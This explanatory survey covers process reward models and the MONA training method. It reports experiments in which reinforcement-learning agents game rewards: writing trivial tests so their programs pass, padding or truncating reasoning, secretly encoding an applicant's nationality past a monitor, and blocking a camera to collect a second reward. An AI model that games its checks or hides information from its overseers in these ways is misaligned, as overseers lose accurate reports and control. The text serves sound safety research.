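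To choose among solutions, a developer needs a single score for each, usually found by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. Either way, one low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score, much as one refuted point is supposed to lose a debate.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of an error that outcome reward misses. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The paper's model answered in two steps.

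| Step | Outcome reward | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Rewarded | Correct |
| There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days | Rewarded | Incorrect |

The final answer, 12, is correct, so outcome reward reinforces the nonsense about days along with the rest of the solution. A developer with an answer key can easily discard solutions with wrong answers. Bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to filter out, and it matters to a pupil learning from the explanation.

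### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared process-based training, in which the model imitated full solutions written by people, with outcome-based training, which used reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Each system sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found a wrong step.

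| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

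Training on final answers produced right answers almost as often, but more of those answers came from reasoning with a wrong step. The figures in the last column are rough. The 12.4%, for instance, would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater seeing it was enough.

The outcome-trained scorer had learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn against expecting the same result outside mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, because manipulating a user may well lead to a high rating.

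The raters who labelled steps for training could also see the reference solution, so they could spot a wrong step without being able to solve the problem. Raters of hard tasks won't have a reference solution.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected and released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. With a scorer trained on these labels, their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample many solutions and keep the one whose worst step scores highest. This beat majority voting and other reward models. However, choosing among finished solutions puts much less optimization pressure on a scorer than training a policy against it does.

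### Labels from judgement and labels from outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to compute them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the standard method. A model continues the solution from a given step *k* times, and an answer key shows how many of the continuations succeed:

estimated value of step = (continuations that reach the right answer) / *k*.

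In the usual version, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. A binary search reduces the number of tests by starting in the middle of the solution and then moving to the half that contains the first failure. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128.

A person's label records whether the step is right. A computed label records whether this particular model can still get the right answer from there, which is a different matter. Suppose the model succeeds in 10% of its continuations from some step. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

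1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

The method labels a wrong step correct 57% of the time if the model occasionally fixes the error later, and labels a right step incorrect 43% of the time if the rest of the problem is hard. The calculation doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to catch wrongly approved steps by having a model read each continuation and mark the original step incorrect if a later step had to repair it.

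In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen group compared scorers trained on computed labels, on a model judge's labels and on the human labels in PRM800K. They tested how well each scorer could pick the best of eight solutions and find the first wrong step. A majority vote among the eight solutions gave the right answer 66.2% of the time.

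| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answers when picking the best of 8 | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from outcomes | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and the worst at picking answers. The differences in picking were small, and no scorer beat the majority vote, but Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The best-of-8 test checks only final answers, so a scorer loses marks when it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

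Developers who tune scorers on that test therefore push them towards judging answers. Four of the open scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The computed labels also failed in the way the arithmetic suggests. The scorer trained on them accepted 91% of flawless solutions to grade-school problems but only 41% of flawless solutions to olympiad problems. For the scorer trained on human labels, the rate fell from 95% to 87%.

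Computed labels still reward the outcome. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as "anchored to the final target". In the face-mask example, the nonsensical step would be labeled "correct" because the solution ends in 12.

This is a serious defect in a countermeasure to evaluator exploitation. The method needs an answer key, and where one exists there is no rater to mislead. If a judge's verdict replaces the key, steps that lead to answers the judge wrongly approved get good labels. The problem is harder to avoid outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an agent acts in the world, it is unclear whether any single action was correct, so developers estimate this from the outcome. An agent that writes easy tests for its own program would get a good label for doing so, because the programs that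 follow tend to pass.

### How well models find the wrong step

The standard test is ProcessBench, which has solutions written by various models to problems from four datasets. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), these range from GSM8K up to Omni-MATH, and each solution carries a mark at its first wrong step or a note that it has none. If *e* is a scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and *c* its accuracy on flawless ones, then

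F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*).

This is the score in the last column of the table above. It is lower for a scorer that does well on only one kind of solution. It differs from the macro-F1 that Elasky and colleagues used for judges.

Zhang and colleagues improved their scorers by training only on solutions for which the computed labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. The resulting scorers reached 73.5 with seven billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a scorer, reached 87.9. So by early 2025, a good general model could judge steps better than an open model trained for the task.

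Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step matter most here, because an outcome check passes them. The larger Qwen scorer found the error in 58% of these solutions, and the smaller one found it in 54%. All the other scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested found it in fewer than half, and one trained on outcome-derived labels found it in 4%.

Later work has not removed the need for human or judge labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the seven-billion-parameter Qwen scorer was still the strongest overall, which the paper attributes to the amount of step labelling behind it. A scorer trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested general models on 100 artificial solutions of seven to ten steps. The best, Gemini 3.1, classified 94% of steps correctly but found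 the first unsupported step in only 83% of solutions.

That gap grows as solutions get longer. If a scorer wrongly flagged 2% of good steps, independently of one another, it would reject 33% of flawless 20-step solutions and 87% of flawless 100-step solutions. Step feedback seems most attractive for long pieces of work, but these need a scorer that almost never raises a false alarm.

### What policies do to step scorers

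Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all the rewards after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with step scorers to this. In an invented example, a policy writes three steps of planning that the scorer rates highly and two steps of mathematics that it correctly marks as wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum of later scores | Credit from the worst later score |
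|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Plan | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under summing, the whole response scores 1.3, but a response that stops after the planning scores 2.4. Cheng and colleagues saw real policies learn to produce thinking without ever solving the problem, and their training with summed scores collapsed almost at once.

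Their remedy, shown in the last column, gives every step up to the worst one the worst score and gives later steps nothing. Policies trained this way on step scores alone roughly matched policies trained on checked answers, in about 30% of the training time. The best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the reward data, and its accuracy averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests. The remedy still leaves an incentive to stop early, because a response with only planning has a worst score of 0.8. Cheng and colleagues also found that some policies shortened their responses to a single step or none.

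Other papers report similar exploits. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found policies repeating needless steps to collect more reward. It suggested rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, because the intermediate scores cancel when the differences are added up. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a policy that failed its assigned problem, appended one that was already solved and received full marks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which its step judge rewarded, and often stopped before delivering a result, so its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

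Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using only a step scorer's feedback and no check on the answer. Its reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed below 4%. Against a scorer from the company Skywork, it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. Against the smaller Qwen scorer, it learned to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because a policy this small could probably solve few of these problems under any reward, but the scorers failed by giving such solutions near-perfect scores.

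Some of that failure was visible before training. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated problems, the Skywork scorer's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen scorer's hardly changed. The Qwen scorer had done very well on ProcessBench, where every solution belongs to its problem. A good benchmark score doesn't show that a scorer will catch errors the benchmark doesn't contain, and a policy in training will produce such errors.

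Most of the successful repairs rely on an outcome check. Cheng and colleagues mixed in checked answers, and the video-editing team faded the step reward out between the 20th and 30th training updates, after which only the outcome reward remained. This approach makes sense where outcomes can be checked, but it doesn't help a developer who turned to step feedback because the judge couldn't check the outcome.

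DeepSeek abandoned step scorers early in its work on R1, its reasoning model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, and because a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers and format instead. "Inevitably" is too strong, given Cheng and colleagues' results, and one laboratory's choice in early 2025 doesn't show what others do now. But *VeriGate* (2026) still calls naive reliance on step scorers as the main reward problematic, and *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that most work on them still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct.

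### What step feedback does for a rater who might be misled

Step feedback makes errors easier to locate. A rater who must approve each line of a proof can't overlook a gap because the conclusion sounds confident, and the resulting label identifies which line the policy should change. Step feedback also reinforces reasoning that people can follow.

But process supervision requires more from the rater. In Uesato and colleagues' example of a computer chip, anyone can reward a layout for low power consumption and small area, but it takes an expert to judge the individual design decisions. They conclude that process supervision can compete in general only if people come to understand more, perhaps with the help of methods such as debate. So when a task is too hard for the rater, step feedback depends on help from another source.

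A policy can also write individual steps to please the scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a scorer rewards steps that look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Some deceptions also aren't in any one step. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained policies supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, chosen to fit. A rater who checked each quotation would have found it genuine, because the fault was in what the argument left out.

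Rewarding steps is riskier when the steps are a model's private reasoning rather than a solution written for others. Penalising private reasoning can make it less informative, because the model may learn to leave out the penalised thoughts without changing what it does. In Google DeepMind's debate runs of August 2026, the judge read the solution and the critique but neither player's private reasoning. A developer using process supervision can likewise score only the steps of the written solution.

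Uesato and colleagues also argue that process supervision removes a motive for tampering. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction gains by making the user easier to satisfy. If each action is rewarded only for how good it looks when taken, an action that changes the user earns nothing extra for that later change. They hadn't tested this, and the argument fails if training adds up the rewards across steps.

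Suppose an agent can open a task in two ways. A careful first step scores 0.9, but the next two steps are hard to do well and score 0.5 each. A convenient first step scores 0.7 and makes the next two easy to approve, at 0.9 each. If training uses the sum of the scores, it favours the convenient opening, by 2.5 to 1.9, even though the rater liked its first step less. Cheng and colleagues' worst-score rule also favours it, by 0.7 to 0.5. The easy tests that Farquhar and colleagues observed arose in a similar way, because the later reward for passing them also reinforced writing them. Only training on the first step's own score favours the careful opening. But if the developer bases that score on outcomes, such as how often later steps succeed, the convenient opening scores higher.

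## Training one step at a time on an overseer's forecast

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive to take a step because it sets up a higher reward later. It trains each step only on that step's own score, which can include a human or model overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, but never the results of later steps.

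David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said on Filan's AI safety research podcast that the project began as a study of process supervision. Some researchers had used that term for this method, but by 2025 it usually meant rewarding individual steps while still optimising the total reward.

MONA is meant to keep an agent from learning plans that the overseer wouldn't recognise as bad even with a critique or a debate. The agent gets no credit for a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee, whether good or bad, so training gives it no reason to learn such plans.

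### The three objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that, in each situation *sᵢ*, takes the action *a* with the largest value of

*r*(*sᵢ*, *a*) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ × *r*(*sⱼ*, π(*sⱼ*))], summing over the later steps *j* = *i* + 1, …, *T*.

Myopic optimisation drops the sum and maximises only

*r*(*sᵢ*, *a*).

MONA also looks at one step only, but its reward has two parts:

*r*ᴵ(*sᵢ*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*sᵢ*, *a*).

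The last column of the table applies the symbols to an agent that writes tests for a programming problem and then writes the program.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| *sᵢ* | The situation at step *i* | The problem, and at step 2 also the tests |
| *a* | An action | The tests, or the program |
| π | The policy, which gives an action for each situation | The language model |
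| *r* | The reward for an action in a situation | A rating of the tests, or the share of tests passed |
| *T* | The last step | 2 |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, if passing the tests counts in full |
| E | The average over the ways the task might continue | The share of tests the program can be expected to pass |
| *r*ᴵ | The immediate reward | The share of tests passed, at step 2 |
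| *r*ᴬ | Approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task | The rating of the tests, at step 1 |

Setting γ to 0 turns the first objective into the second. Approval gives a purely myopic agent a reason to write good tests, which it would otherwise lack because tests achieve nothing until there is a program to run them on.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish MONA from ordinary reinforcement learning by where the agent's foresight comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, most of it comes from optimisation, which credits an action with everything that follows from it, including consequences that no human anticipated. Under MONA, all the foresight that training supplies comes from the reward, so an action earns credit for later consequences only if the overseer expected them. The agent can still act coherently over long stretches,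 much as a model trained to predict one word at a time can write whole paragraphs.

A developer needs to change little in an existing training pipeline. The agent works through the whole task as usual. The developer then splits the record into one-step episodes, gives each step its own reward and runs the usual update. Each step still starts where the previous one ended, but its reward no longer counts towards earlier steps. This saves some computation, though Lindner thought the overhead of collecting approval for every step would probably outweigh the saving.

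### Weak tests and honest tests

Suppose the agent can write honest tests that cover the whole problem, or weak tests that are correct but check only one easy case. The rater can't measure coverage but finds the weak tests slightly odd and marks them down a little. The agent's programs pass 60% of honest tests and all of the weak ones. The figures are invented, and γ is 1.

| First step | Rating of the tests | Expected share passed later | Ordinary training's total | MONA's reward for the first step |
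|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Weak tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the weak tests, because the later gain of 0.4 outweighs the 0.1 lost on the rating. MONA favours the honest tests. At the second step, both methods reward the agent for writing a program that passes whatever tests exist. If the MONA agent has written honest tests, it can raise its reward at this step only by writing programs that pass more of them.

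In this example, ordinary training would lead to the same choice only if the rating counted more than four times as much as the share passed. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, it counted a tenth as much. With that weight, ordinary training would favour weak tests even if the rater gave honest tests full marks and weak ones zero (0.1 + 0.6 against 0 + 1.0). The weight doesn't affect the choice under MONA, because no later reward is added to the rating at the first step.

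MONA favours honest tests only if the rater scores them higher. If honest and trivial tests both scored 0.8, training would favour neither, and the agent would probably keep writing whatever it wrote at the start. Filan objected that trivial tests are also the easiest to write. Lindner replied that a model wouldn't naturally start with them and that people judging a plan would usually find the set-up for a hack at least a bit strange. The overseer therefore has to prefer the honest action at least slightly, but doesn't have to detect the hack.

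### Approval-directed agents

The idea of replacing goals with approval goes back to a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano. The essay, copied on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win.

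The weaker of the two therefore limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might still prefer this to doing the work himself. The ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Hugh could oversee many copies of Arthur at once. They could reflect hours of thought about a decision that Arthur makes in a second, and they could cover much smaller decisions, such as which chess variation to examine next. Hugh could also have assistants, and Arthur could help him become a better overseer for a more capable successor.

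Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. An AI given a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers and hide the problem, whereas if Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody notices.

The essay shows that even an honest and well-informed overseer has to choose ratings that reflect what is at stake. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for a detour, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is lower than the detour's, so Arthur takes the detour.

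MONA turns Christiano's proposal into a training method. Arthur predicts ratings whenever he makes a decision, whereas a MONA agent has learned from past ratings which actions to take. Christiano lists the benefit of hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, but under MONA the overseer may not use the actual result of an action.

One of Christiano's main concerns was that an approval-directed agent might be less useful than one with goals unless its overseer was extremely capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this. The first assumes that the overseer's approval of an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it. A MONA agent then earns at least as much as the expert, because at every step it can pick the action that leaves the expert best placed, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of it. Lindner makes the same point about research, where he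 often recognises excellent proposals that he couldn't have come up with himself.

The second result is that the MONA agent is optimal if approval equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to earn. But this means optimal for the measured reward, including any reward available from hacks. In the testing example, an overseer who perfectly forecast the share of tests passed would give weak tests 1.0 and honest ones 0.6, so MONA would also favour the weak tests. The method is safer only when the overseer's forecast leaves out the hack's payoff, or when the overseer foresees the hack and disapproves.

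### What the incentive theorem shows

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling it. The diagram shows such an incentive when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action through that quantity to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

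In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. Weak tests still make the program easier to write, so the arrow from the first step to the second remains, but the share of tests passed no longer counts toward the agent's reward for writing the tests.

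The theorem follows from the diagram in a few lines and adds little to the definition of the MONA objective, but it makes it easy to see the assumption that no arrow runs from later events back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before giving approval, that adds the arrow and the incentive returns.

The agent still gains by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. Lindner points out that standard RLHF already optimises one response at a time and so is "basically MONA already". In Wen and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training produced coherent arguments for wrong answers, and MONA does not protect against them.

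The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent never carries out a multi-step hack, because the set-up for a hack might happen to look good to the overseer for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues found a small decision problem that shows why a stronger guarantee is hard to prove. An agent chooses between two paths, each of which gives three rewards in a row. The totals below are theirs, and the separate rewards follow an illustration that Lindner gave Filan.

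| Path | Rewards | Total over one step | Total over two steps | Total over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step or all three takes the upper path and ends up with 91, while one that counts two steps takes the lower path and ends up with −91. So a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, and by similar reasoning a short one doesn't always prevent hacking. Lindner says the team found no satisfactory assumptions that would give a strong guarantee. They argue instead that an agent is much less likely to stumble on an elaborate hack than to find one by optimising for it, which seems reasonable as long as good hacks are rare.

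Richard Ngo raised a different objection in a 2020 post against myopic training, which is that an overseer's forecast can be wrong. Filan recalls Ngo's example of an AI that writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it would sell because it was effective propaganda for AI. The danger arises when an overseer foresees the good result but not how it would come about, since one who foresaw neither would have no special reason to approve the paragraph, and one who foresaw both would reject it. Lindner agreed that this could happen but couldn't think of many plausible cases.

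An agent could also acquire goals that differ from its reward, and might use one step to commit its later self to them. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so it can't rule out that an agent with such goals does well in training for other reasons.

### Writing tests and then a program

The first experiment tested the situation in the numerical example. The policy, a small 2024 Google model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for each short programming problem. A frozen copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

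Farquhar and colleagues started from an existing set of basic Python problems and had a larger Gemini model rewrite the ambiguous ones, add new ones and write the reference tests. They trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem had 10 to 20 reference tests, which were not used to calculate the reward. They trained ten times with each method and used the same rewards for both, so the methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the writing of the tests.

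MONA earned less of the measured reward than ordinary training but did better on the reference tests. The lower reward was expected, since MONA doesn't train the model to maximise total reward.

In the transcripts, both agents wrote better programs after 300 to 400 training steps than at the start. But at that stage, on a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. The ordinary agent's tests had narrowed before the hack was clearly visible in the training curves. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value.

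The length penalty made this worse. It took off 0.002 points per character, so a typical program lost between 0.2 and 1 point, and a trivial one lost almost nothing. But the penalty also discouraged a single-step hack that MONA doesn't prevent, in which the program lists the test inputs and returns the expected output for each.

The MONA agent also tried weak tests during training, but training didn't reinforce them. The reason isn't entirely clear. Lindner thinks the rater probably gave somewhat higher marks to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions were to check validity and correctness. Those instructions also described the final score as a measure of the tests' overall quality and effectiveness, which may have encouraged this. The result therefore applies to an overseer with a vague preference for good tests. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone,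 so it is unknown what would happen without that preference.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without that prompt, ordinary training still produced the hack and MONA still didn't, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The MONA agent's rising scores on the reference tests with the prompt therefore show recovery from an artificial handicap, and are weak evidence that MONA can teach a model new skills.

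### Reviewing loan applications

The second experiment tested whether an agent would hide forbidden information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. It then decided whether to accept or reject the applicant using only the summary. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and penalized any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality.

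The team constructed the data so that using nationality would pay. An applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) pointed to the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality did so every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents five times with each method, and both kinds of agent soon wrote summaries that the monitor barely penalized. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agents scored near the maximum of 1, which should have been impossible without information about nationality. To confirm the cause, the team changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct label the same. Only the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. Their summaries therefore carried information about nationality that the monitor didn't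 notice, and their decisions depended on it.

Farquhar and colleagues believe this was the first time that standard reinforcement learning had led a language model to hide information in this way without anyone suggesting it. The experiment is weaker evidence that penalties teach models to hide things, because the ordinary agent still concealed nationality in a run where the team had accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the agent received more reward for mentioning it. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions therefore seems to have mattered more than the monitor in this experiment.

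The team also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and comparing its decisions with the agents' own. Early in ordinary training, the agent did little better than the untrained copy, so most of its performance came from the summary alone. Later it did much better, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, roughly twice the untrained copy's score, which corresponds to about 70% correct decisions against 60%, because it had learned to use cash flow.

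Approval contributed very little here because the monitor only penalised references to nationality. There were hardly any, so the MONA agent had almost nothing to learn from at the first step. Lindner suggests that its summaries remained useful because the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. With a long document and a short summary, the overseer would also have to judge whether the summary included the right facts. The loan experiment therefore shows what myopic optimisation does, but gives little evidence about whether an overseer's forecasts can guide an agent.

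Filan noticed that the result might also have failed if a summary reflected nationality by accident, through some slight difference in wording. The MONA agent's second step earns reward for correct decisions, so training would encourage the agent to pick up on any such difference. This didn't happen. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not capable enough, and he thought it might still happen with stronger training. Accidental traces are more likely to be useful when the agent needs only one bit of information, as it did here, than when it needs a complicated message.

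### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used longer tasks but no language models. Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn the reward twice.

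Suppose the intended solution takes 8 moves and the hack takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. An agent that looks ahead only a few moves counts the penalty for blocking the camera but not the second reward, so it has no reason to block the camera.

The team based approval on a computed policy that pushes in exactly one box, scoring each move by how well that policy would do afterwards. A move that only prepares to block the camera gets no extra approval because it brings the policy no closer to its goal. The team then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of moves over which training adds up rewards, from 1 to the full 50. The agent with a horizon of 1, which is MONA, pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed fewer moves and eventually from every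 starting position.

Approval in the first set of runs came from a policy that had already solved the task, so the MONA agent could do well just by following it. The team therefore added random errors to the scores. With very noisy approval, a horizon of 1 was often too short for the agent to finish the task, but it still did what the designers wanted over a range of longer horizons. The range shrank as the noise grew, though by less than Lindner had expected. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval.

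Random errors are an easy test, because they don't favour any particular plan. A human overseer's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, and Lindner expects such errors to be more of a problem, especially if they favour the first steps of a hack.

These results came from an exact calculation of the best policy. When the team trained small neural networks instead, the average over ten runs was similar. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in one box. Another test examined whether MONA works by removing the reward for hacking, or only by steering the agent towards good first moves so that it never discovers the hack. The team started from a policy that always hacked, and MONA removed the hack in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Changing the incentives was therefore enough to stop the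 hacking.

### What the experiments leave out

In both experiments with language models, the agent took only two steps. It made one intermediate product, which the overseer rated, and then took one more action. A coding agent that works for hours makes hundreds of choices, many of them hard to evaluate before their results are known. An overseer's small errors could add up to a wasteful or useless course of action, even if no single step was a hack. Camera Dropbox had up to 50 steps, but its approval came from a computed solution, which no overseer of a real task would have.

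The researchers also built every environment to contain a hack that was profitable and easy to recognise. A controlled test required this, but the results therefore don't measure how often ordinary training finds multi-step hacks in realistic work. An abandoned experiment suggests that ordinary training sometimes fails to find them. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of cooperation but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think the cause was probably the difficulty of training two agents over long episodes.

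The choice of environments may also have made MONA look better. The team chose tasks in which the measured reward was wrong, so an agent that pursued it less effectively could do better by the designers' standards. Where the measured reward is accurate, the same restriction would reduce performance, and these experiments do not measure by how much. Lindner described the experiments as models of particular failures, not as a way anyone would build a coding agent. The team had wanted more realistic tasks, but at the time language-model agents rarely tried sensible strategies on longer ones, so training had little to reinforce.

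## Choosing the approver and the length of a step

A developer who uses MONA must decide how to produce the approval for each step and how much work counts as one step. Both decisions trade safety against performance. An approver who knows more about how a plan will turn out can reward better plans, but may also pass on the reward for a hack. A longer step gives the agent more room both to find a good solution and to deceive.

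### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions in roughly decreasing order of safety. Approval depends increasingly on what actually happens after the step as you move down the table.

| How the approver rates a step | What the agent can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step would help | Steps the overseer could build on | Rejecting good plans that are beyond the overseer |
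| The overseer predicts how useful the step is, assuming the agent carries on | Plans the overseer can follow but couldn't carry out | Wrong forecasts |
| The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team | Plans that only the forecaster understands | The forecaster foresees a hack's payoff but doesn't report the hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | Steps that work out well in the overseer's hands | The agent nudges the overseer into completing a hack |
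| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most of what ordinary training would find | Hacks that also work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything ordinary training would find | Every hack ordinary training would find |

Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the best form of approval will often be an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be, made without watching what the agent does next. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

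The forecast can come from a fixed rule, a reward model, a language model or a long investigation, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it. That helps the overseer follow a complicated plan, but it gives the agent another chance to persuade the overseer.

Delegating to a better forecaster is risky because the overseer may not learn what the forecast is based on. In a prediction market, people bet on a result and the price serves as the forecast. If a market rated the summaries in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bet accordingly. None of them would have to tell the overseer why, so the overseer would approve the hack without knowing about it. The MONA team later stressed that overseers should approve only results they expect to come about in a way they can imagine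 and accept, rather than obtain a highly accurate prediction of the result and rate that.

The overseer's own forecast can fail in the same way, as in Ngo's example of the AI that writes a book. Filan gave another case, in which an agent sets up a company and the overseer can predict its profits but not its methods. A ban on approving such steps would be hard to apply because it would cover almost anything that pursues a goal on the agent's behalf, including a friend the agent asks for help. Lindner agreed that this is the central difficulty in designing approval and had no general solution.

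### Approval from a frozen model

A developer who prefers to compute approval automatically could have a frozen copy of a model finish the task from where the agent's step ended, then use the final score as the approval for that step. Researchers calculate outcome-derived step labels in much the same way. The method looks safe because the frozen model never learns, so the agent can't develop a code with its future self.

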